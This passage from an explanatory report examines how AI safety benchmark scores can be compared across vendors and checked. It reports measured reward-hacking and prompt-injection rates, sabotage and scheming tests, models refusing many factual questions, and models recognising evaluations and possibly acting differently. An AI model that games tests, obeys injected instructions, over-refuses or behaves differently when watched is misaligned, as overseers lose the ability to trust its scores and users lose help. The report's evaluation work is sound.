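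The grader is a bigger problem. Checked against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At that rate, it would flag more than a third of the responses from a perfectly safe system, but during the run it flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses under attack. The measured error rates therefore can't have held during the run, and nobody can use them to correct its results. Maple and colleagues argue that comparing every system with the same reference absorbs some of the grader's errors, but they acknowledge that errors may vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this problem, which makes small differences in these results unreliable.

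MLCommons publishes the scoring rubric, the rules for a violation, the grader's error rates, and each system's overall grade and gap. It withholds the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the identity of the grader models, partly to stop developers from tuning their systems to them and partly because the attacks could help criminals. Authorized auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions. Developers got 14 days' notice and could have blocked publication only if their license prohibited benchmarking, but none of the licenses did. MLCommons also withheld each system's results for individual hazards because it could not yet calculate reliable margins of error for them.

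The secrecy is incomplete because the 264 original prompts came from the public practice set. A model trained on them would have a lower unsafe rate on those prompts and, if the training didn't carry over to the rewritten versions, a wider gap between the two rates. MLCommons plans to draw the prompts for later versions of the benchmark from the private set.

NIST's face recognition tests, which run every developer's software on the same secret images, are a more established model for comparing vendors on hidden data. Face recognition software can miss fewer true matches by accepting more false ones, so NIST sets each product to the same false match rate and then compares how often they miss a true match. To compare chatbots fairly, a tester would similarly look at the unsafe responses of products that refuse about the same share of harmless requests. That is harder to arrange because chatbots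 don't have a single threshold that a tester can adjust.

NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE) extends this approach to other kinds of AI. Outside organizations can supply the datasets. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and reports its scores with measures of uncertainty. At launch in July 2026, the program had three tests and results from only one model, so it couldn't yet compare models. Developers who expect to do badly may not volunteer. NIST also warns that results on the current small set of tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data.

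Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to compare models from competing vendors on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give rates for two of the benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The other measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

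| Test | Among the lowest rates | Among the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% each | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; xAI Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Prompt injection, up to 15 attacks | Google Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

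Google has one model near the bottom of one test and two different models at the top of the other, which is a good reason not to rank whole companies.

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models are hard to interpret. A model would get roughly 4.1% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, and 0.8% by cheating a fifth of the time in that one scenario. The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models could therefore come from a single scenario, and a different set of 25 might reverse it. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25, so its difference from the leaders is much harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios.

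The prompt injection rates allow for up to 15 attacks, so they aren't comparable with a vendor's own rate for single attacks. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack, and Kimi's 64.7% to about 7%. Moonshot could truthfully report either figure for Kimi.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It has developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Fakti.bg counts those tests among the tracker's 17, while UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes them as separate. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favoritism. Still, a vendor that helps write a test knows more about it than its competitors do, so buyers should ask which tests Nvidia worked on and whether Gray Swan keeps the test items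 private.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI swapped tests

Vendors can also compare models by running their private safety tests on each other's. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their public models in the summer of 2025, and each relaxed some of its outer filters so that the tests could run. Anthropic contributed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI contributed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have replaced all six, but the exercise is still one of the best illustrations of what goes wrong when a vendor applies its private test to a competitor's models.

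In Anthropic's main test for *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns with each model. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most measures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. They warn that the absolute scores have no meaning because the scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

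When Bowman and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the tester, with mostly short exchanges and 50 runs per model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. Its earlier lead therefore depended partly on the tester's style of attack.

OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, such as translations or past-tense phrasing. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI (2025) concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors. The grader often marked polite redirections as compliance, and the Claude models redirected users more than OpenAI's models did. In one case, a user posing as a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 instead explained which screening criteria are legitimate, and the grader marked this as a failure.

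The harness also caused problems because Anthropic had built it for Claude, and it passed tool commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the harness. A less capable agent can look safer because it can't complete the harmful task.

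Some test items were biased against the company that wrote them. In one OpenAI test, people had searched for conversations that made OpenAI's models break their instructions, and the testers replayed those conversations to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3, but nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses in the same way. OpenAI had also developed nearly all of its 13 scheming scenarios, which test for deception and sabotage, against its own smaller reasoning models. It ran each scenario 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the companies' models.

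Refusals also complicated the comparison. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. They made far fewer false statements than o3, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in a test about real people. Which company did better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

Neither company claimed to have produced a precise ranking, and OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". One comparison is fairly well supported. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the other models at resisting misuse in both Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's jailbreak test. The companies wrote those tests separately and used different graders, so the same flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

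### When a cross-vendor statement is justified

A vendor or evaluator can justify saying that one system gave fewer unsafe responses than another if the comparison meets five conditions:

1. Both systems answered the same items, and neither vendor trained or tuned its system on them.
2. The same written definition of failure applied to both, and people checked the grader's decisions for each system separately.
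3. The testers made the same number of attempts on each item, made the same choice about filters, and used a harness that works properly with both systems.
4. The testers also measured how often each system refused harmless requests.
5. The interval for the difference between the rates excludes zero, after allowing for related items.

The statement should also be no broader than the test. Such a comparison can support the claim "Version 3 of our assistant gave fewer unsafe responses than version 2 of theirs to 1,000 refund-fraud prompts, with one attempt per prompt." To claim "Our assistant is safer than theirs," the vendor would need similar results across the hazards that matter to the customer, or an agreed way of weighing one hazard against another.

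If a condition isn't met, the default should be to report the two results separately and not rank them. An exception is when the mismatch clearly favors the system that did worse. Suppose testers got unsafe responses to 2% of requests from one assistant after ten attempts at each, and to 5% of the same requests from another after one attempt at each. More attempts could only raise the 5% figure, so the first assistant did better even though it faced more attempts.

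The example vendor and its competitor fail the first condition, so the client can't use their failure rates of 0.3% and 0.1% to choose between the assistants. The client could run both products on its own prompts, but it would need about 8,000 prompts per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between those two rates. If harder prompts raised the failure rates to 5% and 2%, about 600 per assistant would be enough, but the result would rank the assistants on hard prompts and not on ordinary customer conversations.

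## Reproducing a public score and verifying a private one

The example vendor's client can't use private failure rates to rank the vendor against a competitor, but it can still ask whether the vendor's own two results are right. The public result, 0 unsafe responses in 1,000, is harder to reproduce than it seems, even though the client can get the same items. The client can't get the items behind the private result, 6 unsafe responses in 2,000, but the vendor has several ways to let outsiders check it.

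### Three ways to repeat a test

The client could run the vendor's code with the same settings, grader and version of the assistant. A matching score would show that the vendor ran the test it described and counted correctly. But the rerun would repeat any mistake in the code or the grader.

If the client wrote its own harness for the same 1,000 items, a matching score would show that the zero doesn't depend on the vendor's settings and grader. Neither kind of re-run would reveal contamination, because an assistant that has trained on the items will probably pass them again. To test the broader claim that the assistant handles such requests safely, the client needs new items of the same kind, like the GSM1k problems that Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K. A worse score on new items wouldn't mean the vendor had misreported the old one.

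Even an exact re-run can give a different result, because a model's responses vary from run to run. If the assistant responds unsafely 0.1% of the time on these items, a run of 1,000 has a 37% chance of no failures and a 63% chance of at least one. So a client that finds one failure has no reason to accuse the vendor of lying.

### Why public items aren't enough

Even a short multiple-choice benchmark can be run in different ways. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a public set of 198 science questions, and found differences in the instructions to the model and in the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. When Epoch varied both for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that spread with so few questions.

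For agents, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) matters more. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The company that hosts the model can also affect the score. Epoch found that some hosts of open models returned empty or cut-off replies, and one ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. If a safety test counts empty replies as safe, an unreliable connection will make the model look safer than it is.

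Finally, the developer may update or withdraw the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need continued access to the same version to replicate a result. The example vendor should therefore keep the tested version available and publish its settings and grader with its score. Epoch AI goes further on its benchmarking site, showing the prompt, response and score for each question and sharing the code.

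### What Epoch found when it re-ran GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI also checked whether developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores matched its own. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model it had run the test on and treated its own score as the true one. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two scores really agreed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score (standard error) | p-value |
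|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% (2.2) | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% (3.2) | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% (3.2) | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% (2.8) | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% (2.0) | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% (2.6) | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% (2.7) | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% (2.7) | 0.32 |

On average, the published scores were about 0.7 points higher than Epoch's. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed.) None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

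The test could easily miss a modest exaggeration, though. With these standard errors, a developer would have to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points before the gap became statistically significant. The standard errors are also probably too large for this comparison. They are about as large as we would expect from sampling 198 questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so that source of uncertainty should mostly cancel out.

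Some scores outside this comparison did not match. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but says that evaluators often don't publish enough detail to identify the cause. OpenAI announced two scores for o3-mini on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. One was 10% or less and the other was at least 25%. A commenter who had run Epoch's own test wrote in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that o3-mini scored 11%, and that the public probably couldn't get the higher performance.

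All these scores measure ability, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The scores suggest that well-known developers usually report their results on simple public benchmarks accurately. They are weaker evidence about safety scores, which depend more on the grader.

### Ways to make a private number checkable

An outsider who can't run a private test needs other evidence for the reported score. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence by how firmly they connect that score to a real test.

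| What the owner provides | What an outsider can establish | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | What the test is meant to measure | The items, the run and the score |
| Hash published in advance | The items haven't changed since that date | The run and the score |
| Random sample of items | Roughly what share of the items are sound | The run and the score |
| Transcripts | Whether the grader judged those answers correctly | That the transcripts are genuine and complete |
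| Third-party re-run | An independent tester got a similar score | The tester, and the version the owner supplied |
| Secure hardware | A particular model got this score on particular items | The chip maker, and the quality of the items |
| Cryptographic proof | The same, without trusting a chip maker | The quality of the items |

A higher-ranked method doesn't always provide better evidence of safety. For example, a human tester might notice that half the fraud items are harmless questions, a flaw that a cryptographic proof can't detect.

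FrontierMath shows how little a published design can reveal about a benchmark's items. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its code and 12 sample problems, but keeps the other problems private. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

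An outside auditor could have caught this sooner by checking a random sample of items, as *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes. If 5% or more of the items are faulty, the chance that 100 random items are all sound is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The example vendor could let an auditor check 100 of its 2,000 items and then retire those 100.

Even if the sample contained no faulty items, the whole set could still contain nearly 100. If those items were too easy, excluding them would barely change the failure rate, since 6 failures in 1,900 is still about 0.3%. But six faulty items could account for every failure the vendor reported, so the auditor should also read all six failed conversations.

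Transcripts let outsiders check the system's answers as well as the questions. CAISI advises evaluators to share them, or a representative subset if they need to hold out the rest. Evaluators who can't share any can still publish their settings and explain how they looked for cheating. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without.

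The post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that third parties re-run an evaluation with both a standard harness and the company's own, and publish both scores. But time is often short. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three levels of access, from sending prompts and reading answers to examining and retraining the model with full information about it. Sending prompts is enough to check the vendor's 0.3%, but the evaluator also needs evidence that it is testing the version customers will use.

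### When both sides have secrets

An outside evaluator and a developer may each need something that the other wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. If P is the information a party wants to keep private and R is the information it needs from the other, the problem exists when

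P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. Developers want to protect their model's weights, training data and safeguards, but evaluators may need some of that information, or a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what it can do. Evaluators want to hide their test items and methods, but developers want assurance that evaluators are following the agreed rules, and the obvious way to get it is to watch them work.

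Current practice favors the developer, because most outside evaluators send their items through its API. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers' promises not to retain data cover evaluators, or whether anyone could verify those promises. A developer might also supply one version of a model for testing and release another. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how they ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it wouldn't need to detect the test this way.

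One objection to secret evaluations is that they can be poor, and outsiders should be able to scrutinize them. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators without publishing their test items. Another objection is that developers can help evaluators who share their plans. Anthropic, for instance, said it could have helped one outside evaluator find more concerning behavior if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Their approach seems right for a test that supports a safety claim, where independence matters more than speed, but cooperation may be better when the only goal is to find flaws.

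One suggested solution is a neutral intermediary, though developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust it. Cryptography and secure hardware could reduce the need for that trust.

### Publishing a hash in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always produces the same string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file that produces that string.

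The vendor would put its items, scoring rule and grading instructions into one file, along with the exact version of the assistant it plans to test. It would encrypt the file, publish the hash and then run the test. When it retires the items, it can release the file and the key. Anyone can then compute the hash and confirm that the vendor didn't remove difficult items or change the definition of a failure after seeing the results.

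Publishing a hash of the test set takes almost no effort, but it proves nothing until someone sees the file. Even then, it doesn't show that the vendor ran the test or reported the score honestly. The vendor could also publish hashes for ten test sets and later reveal only the set with the best result, so a client should ask how many hashes the vendor has published.

Rajore and colleagues use a related method that doesn't require releasing everything. The owner makes a separate commitment to each item, which keeps the item hidden and prevents the owner from changing it. The auditor then picks items at random, and the owner reveals only those. A dishonest owner could still show the auditor a good set and test the model on a different one. To rule this out, the owner must prove that the test used the committed items, which is easier with secure hardware.

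### Running the test on secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's operator can't read or change what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to let a developer and an auditor run a test without revealing their secrets to each other:

1. The secure environment starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software and the key.
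2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted items and scoring code.
3. The secure environment decrypts everything, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, items and code. The record goes into a public log.
5. A customer who later uses the model in a secure environment receives signed evidence that it is the model that got this score.

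The last step addresses the worry that a developer will test one version and sell another.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's secure environment used ordinary processors, so the model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar unprotected processors and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The team also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, so the signed scores don't quite apply to the original. Compression probably explains part of the model's lower score on a general knowledge test (51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model).

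Graphics chips with a secure mode have removed most of this overhead. Rajore and colleagues found that Nvidia's H100 took only about 1% longer per item in that mode when running a 7-billion-parameter model. For Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a slowdown of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable slowdown, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. These tests measured how fast models run, not complete audits, but they suggest that slower computation is no longer a strong reason to avoid secure hardware.

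*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends the idea beyond benchmarks to AI systems that assess grant proposals, where applicants might hide instructions to the model in the text.

The signed record is only as reliable as the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several secure environments. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from different makers, but the model or the test items could leak from each additional machine. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling deployed AI systems and found none adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources.

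Secure hardware also can't show that the items were good or that the grader judged them correctly. The developer may still have trained on similar items, or tested fifty versions elsewhere and brought only the best one to the audit. An evaluator could investigate the training data separately. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial that tested whether outsiders can check a model's training data for dangerous biological knowledge without being able to read the data directly.

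### Proving the score with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It translates the model's calculations into a very large set of equations, runs the model on an item, and commits to the intermediate results. The verifier then uses random challenges to test whether the equations hold. In practice, a hash function usually generates the challenges, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. A developer that used a different model or changed the answer would almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, without learning the weights.

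A proof of a safety score must cover the test items, the grader's decisions and the final count, as well as each answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed value on a given set of evaluation texts. The developer can't substitute other weights or change the scoring objective. The evaluation texts are public, so the method can verify a public score without re-running the evaluation, but it would need an extra layer to verify a private one.

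The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If each of the vendor's 2,000 items needed one such pass, the proofs would take about 19 days on one graphics chip, not counting any proof of the grader's work. A newer system from the company Attestable handles 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the same number of tokens would take about 21 hours. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in hardware and level of security, but the newer figure casts doubt on the claim in the grant-evaluation paper, published in April 2026, that such proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

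Another cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, hides the items from the developer and the weights from the evaluator while they run the test together. In a test by Rajore and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as in an ordinary run. The two computers exchanged about 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 items.

A proof applies only to the calculation it encodes, often a version of the model with rounded numbers. If the product adds filters, or the developer later changes the model, the proof no longer describes what customers use. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) suggests attaching a proof to every answer so users can confirm which model produced it.

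### A sealed exam

A test's owner could keep it secret until everyone has taken it and then publish everything. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes such an exam. The organizers announce the rules in advance but conceal the problems and even the types of task. They publish a hash of the encrypted problems. Developers then commit to a fixed version of their model, and the organizers run every model with the same harness. Afterwards they release the problems, scoring code and harness.

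This would prevent a developer from choosing the best of many results. Cruz and Aji cite research that found one company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before releasing one. A sealed exam also makes the mutual privacy problem less serious. The developer may see the items when they pass through its API, but by then its entry should be fixed, and the organizers won't use the items again.

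But the organizers can't confirm that a model behind an API stays fixed. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few items to detect changes, and reporting results for API models separately from those for models the organizers run themselves. They also acknowledge that a small exam may not represent the full range of tasks, and that new problems can resemble old ones in the training data.

Nobody has yet tried the full exam. It would suit a single safety test before a major release better than frequent testing, because each round needs new items. If the items include working attacks, publishing them could help criminals. Cruz and Aji suggest publishing such items later or removing the most dangerous details.

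### Who pays for the private test, and who owns it

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the connection to OpenAI, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized.

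According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically.

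Besiroglu defended Epoch in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, writing that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and had supported creating a holdout set. He added that developers themselves benefit from uncontaminated tests. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But in comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

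In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even the holdout was not fully hidden, because OpenAI would see the problem statements and lack only the solutions. Withholding the solutions is a meaningful protection for hard mathematics, though a company could pay people to solve the problems. It would offer almost no protection on a safety test, where the answer is usually a refusal.

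None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch favored it. Epoch's score of 11% for o3-mini, well below OpenAI's figure, is some evidence that Epoch was willing to publish results its funder might not like. The problem is that outsiders had to rely on a verbal agreement they hadn't known about when they first saw the score.

Scale AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks on SEAL. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that this could bias the rankings even if everyone acts in good faith. If the same people write training data and judge answers, they may prefer models that learned to write as they do.

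To illustrate this, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the staff of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two models' responses to 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that same model only 39.1% of the time, so the choice of judge changed the result by more than 11 percentage points. The experiment shows that this bias is possible, but not how large it is at Scale AI, because language models may favor familiar writing more or less than people do.

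When it launched the SEAL rankings, Scale AI promised neutrality, qualified experts and published methods, and said that it funds the rankings itself (*Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024). It has a rule against ranking models that may have seen the prompts, and it grays out any exceptions. That rule reduces contamination but doesn't address the possibility that Scale's judges prefer models trained on Scale's data. Scale also said it planned to have outside organizations review its work. That could address the concern if the reviewers compared the judges' verdicts with those of people who had never written training data for Scale.

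Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* goes further and proposes nonprofit evaluators with several funders, none of them dominant, and no company representatives on their boards. The example vendor will probably have to pay its evaluator directly. It should tell the client this, along with who owns the private items, who saw them before the test, and whether the evaluator could have published a bad result without the vendor's permission.

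## Judging how strong a claim each number supports

Even if an outside evaluator confirms that the example vendor counted correctly, the client still has to decide how much the result should raise its confidence in the assistant. A good score is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would be unlikely to get it.

### Calculating evidential weight

The evidential weight of a result is how much likelier that result is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe:

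weight = P(result | safe) / P(result | unsafe).

Statisticians call this weight a likelihood ratio. The client multiplies their existing odds that the system is safe by this ratio to get the new odds. "Safe" needs a definite meaning, such as a failure rate below 1% in the client's own conversations.

Suppose the client starts with even odds that the assistant is safe. The vendor chooses one private test before running anything, and the assistant passes. If 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones pass that test, the weight of a pass is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds become 19 to 1, and the client's confidence rises from 50% to 95%.

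Now suppose the vendor ran 20 such tests and reported only the best result. Nearly every safe system would pass at least one. If the tests are independent, about 64% of unsafe systems would too (1 − 0.95²⁰). The vendor's report would contain the same sentence, but the client's confidence should rise only to about 61%.

A leaked public test could be even weaker evidence. If 70% of unsafe systems pass because they trained on the test items, a pass raises the client's confidence to about 58%.

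| Evidence | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Weight | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private test, fixed in advance | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| Best of 20 private tests | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Leaked public test | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |

All these pass rates are assumptions. Measuring them would take a large collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe, which evaluators rarely have.

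The share of unsafe systems that pass affects the client's final confidence most. For the test fixed in advance, lowering the pass rate of safe systems from 95% to 80% reduces that confidence by only a point, to 94%, while raising the pass rate of unsafe systems from 5% to 20% reduces it to 83%. The client's starting confidence matters too. A client that began at 20% would reach 83% after the test fixed in advance, but only 25% after the leaked one.

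The figure for the best of 20 depends heavily on how independent the tests are. If the same unsafe systems pass all 20 tests, choosing the best result leaves the client's confidence at 95%. If the 20 tests are equivalent to five independent ones, it falls to about 82%.

The client often doesn't know whether the vendor chose which result to report after seeing them all. If it thinks there is an even chance of that, a pass should raise its confidence that the system is safe to about 74%. An honest vendor that can't prove it fixed the test in advance therefore loses nearly half of the increase in confidence that its result would otherwise justify. A vendor that ran 20 tests should report them all. On these assumptions, a safe system passes 19 on average and an unsafe one passes one, so the full list would leave little doubt about whether the system is safe.

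Adding more items of the same kind does little to strengthen a safety claim if unsafe systems can pass for reasons other than chance. If chance were the only source of error, the vendor's 6 failures in 2,000 would be about 900 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.3% as at 1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that an assistant with a true rate of 1% would perform like one with a rate of 0.3% on this test, because the staff wrote easy items or the engineers tuned the assistant on similar ones. The result would then be only about 10 times as likely at 0.3% as at 1%, and a set of 20,000 items would hardly raise that ratio.

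### Publishing only the best result

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. Companies could test model variants there privately and did not have to publish the scores of those they didn't release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked these private tests from January to March 2025. They found that Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when the Arena's separate vision leaderboard was included.

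The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, on the Arena as on a developer's own private set. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The Arena replied that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. It said the paper's simulated gain of 100 points depended on a variance that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It also said that any company may test as many variants as the system has room for, and that helping companies find their best model is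 good. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first reply, on social media, did not address companies testing dozens of models and publishing only the best score.

The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the higher of two scores is exploiting noise. The point about new votes is stronger, because a lucky score should drift back toward the model's true level if users keep voting after the release. The Arena also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

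Nobody outside the companies and the Arena knows how much Meta gained, since Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's variants. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the Arena. The Arena measures what users prefer, which may have little to do with safety. Still, selective publication happened there even though the prompts were new and an outside organization ran the votes. On a safety test with a fixed set of items, no new votes come in to correct a lucky result, so the exaggeration lasts until someone tests the released model on different items.

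### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behavior. This can make a score misleading even if the vendor fixes the test in advance, keeps every item secret and publishes every result.

The UK's AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the research, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on it, gives the 96% figure. A model that considers this possibility hasn't necessarily concluded that it is being tested, or acted differently. But the rate is so high that excluding these cases would leave almost nothing to analyze, whereas OpenAI could exclude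 the coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion and still have most of its data.

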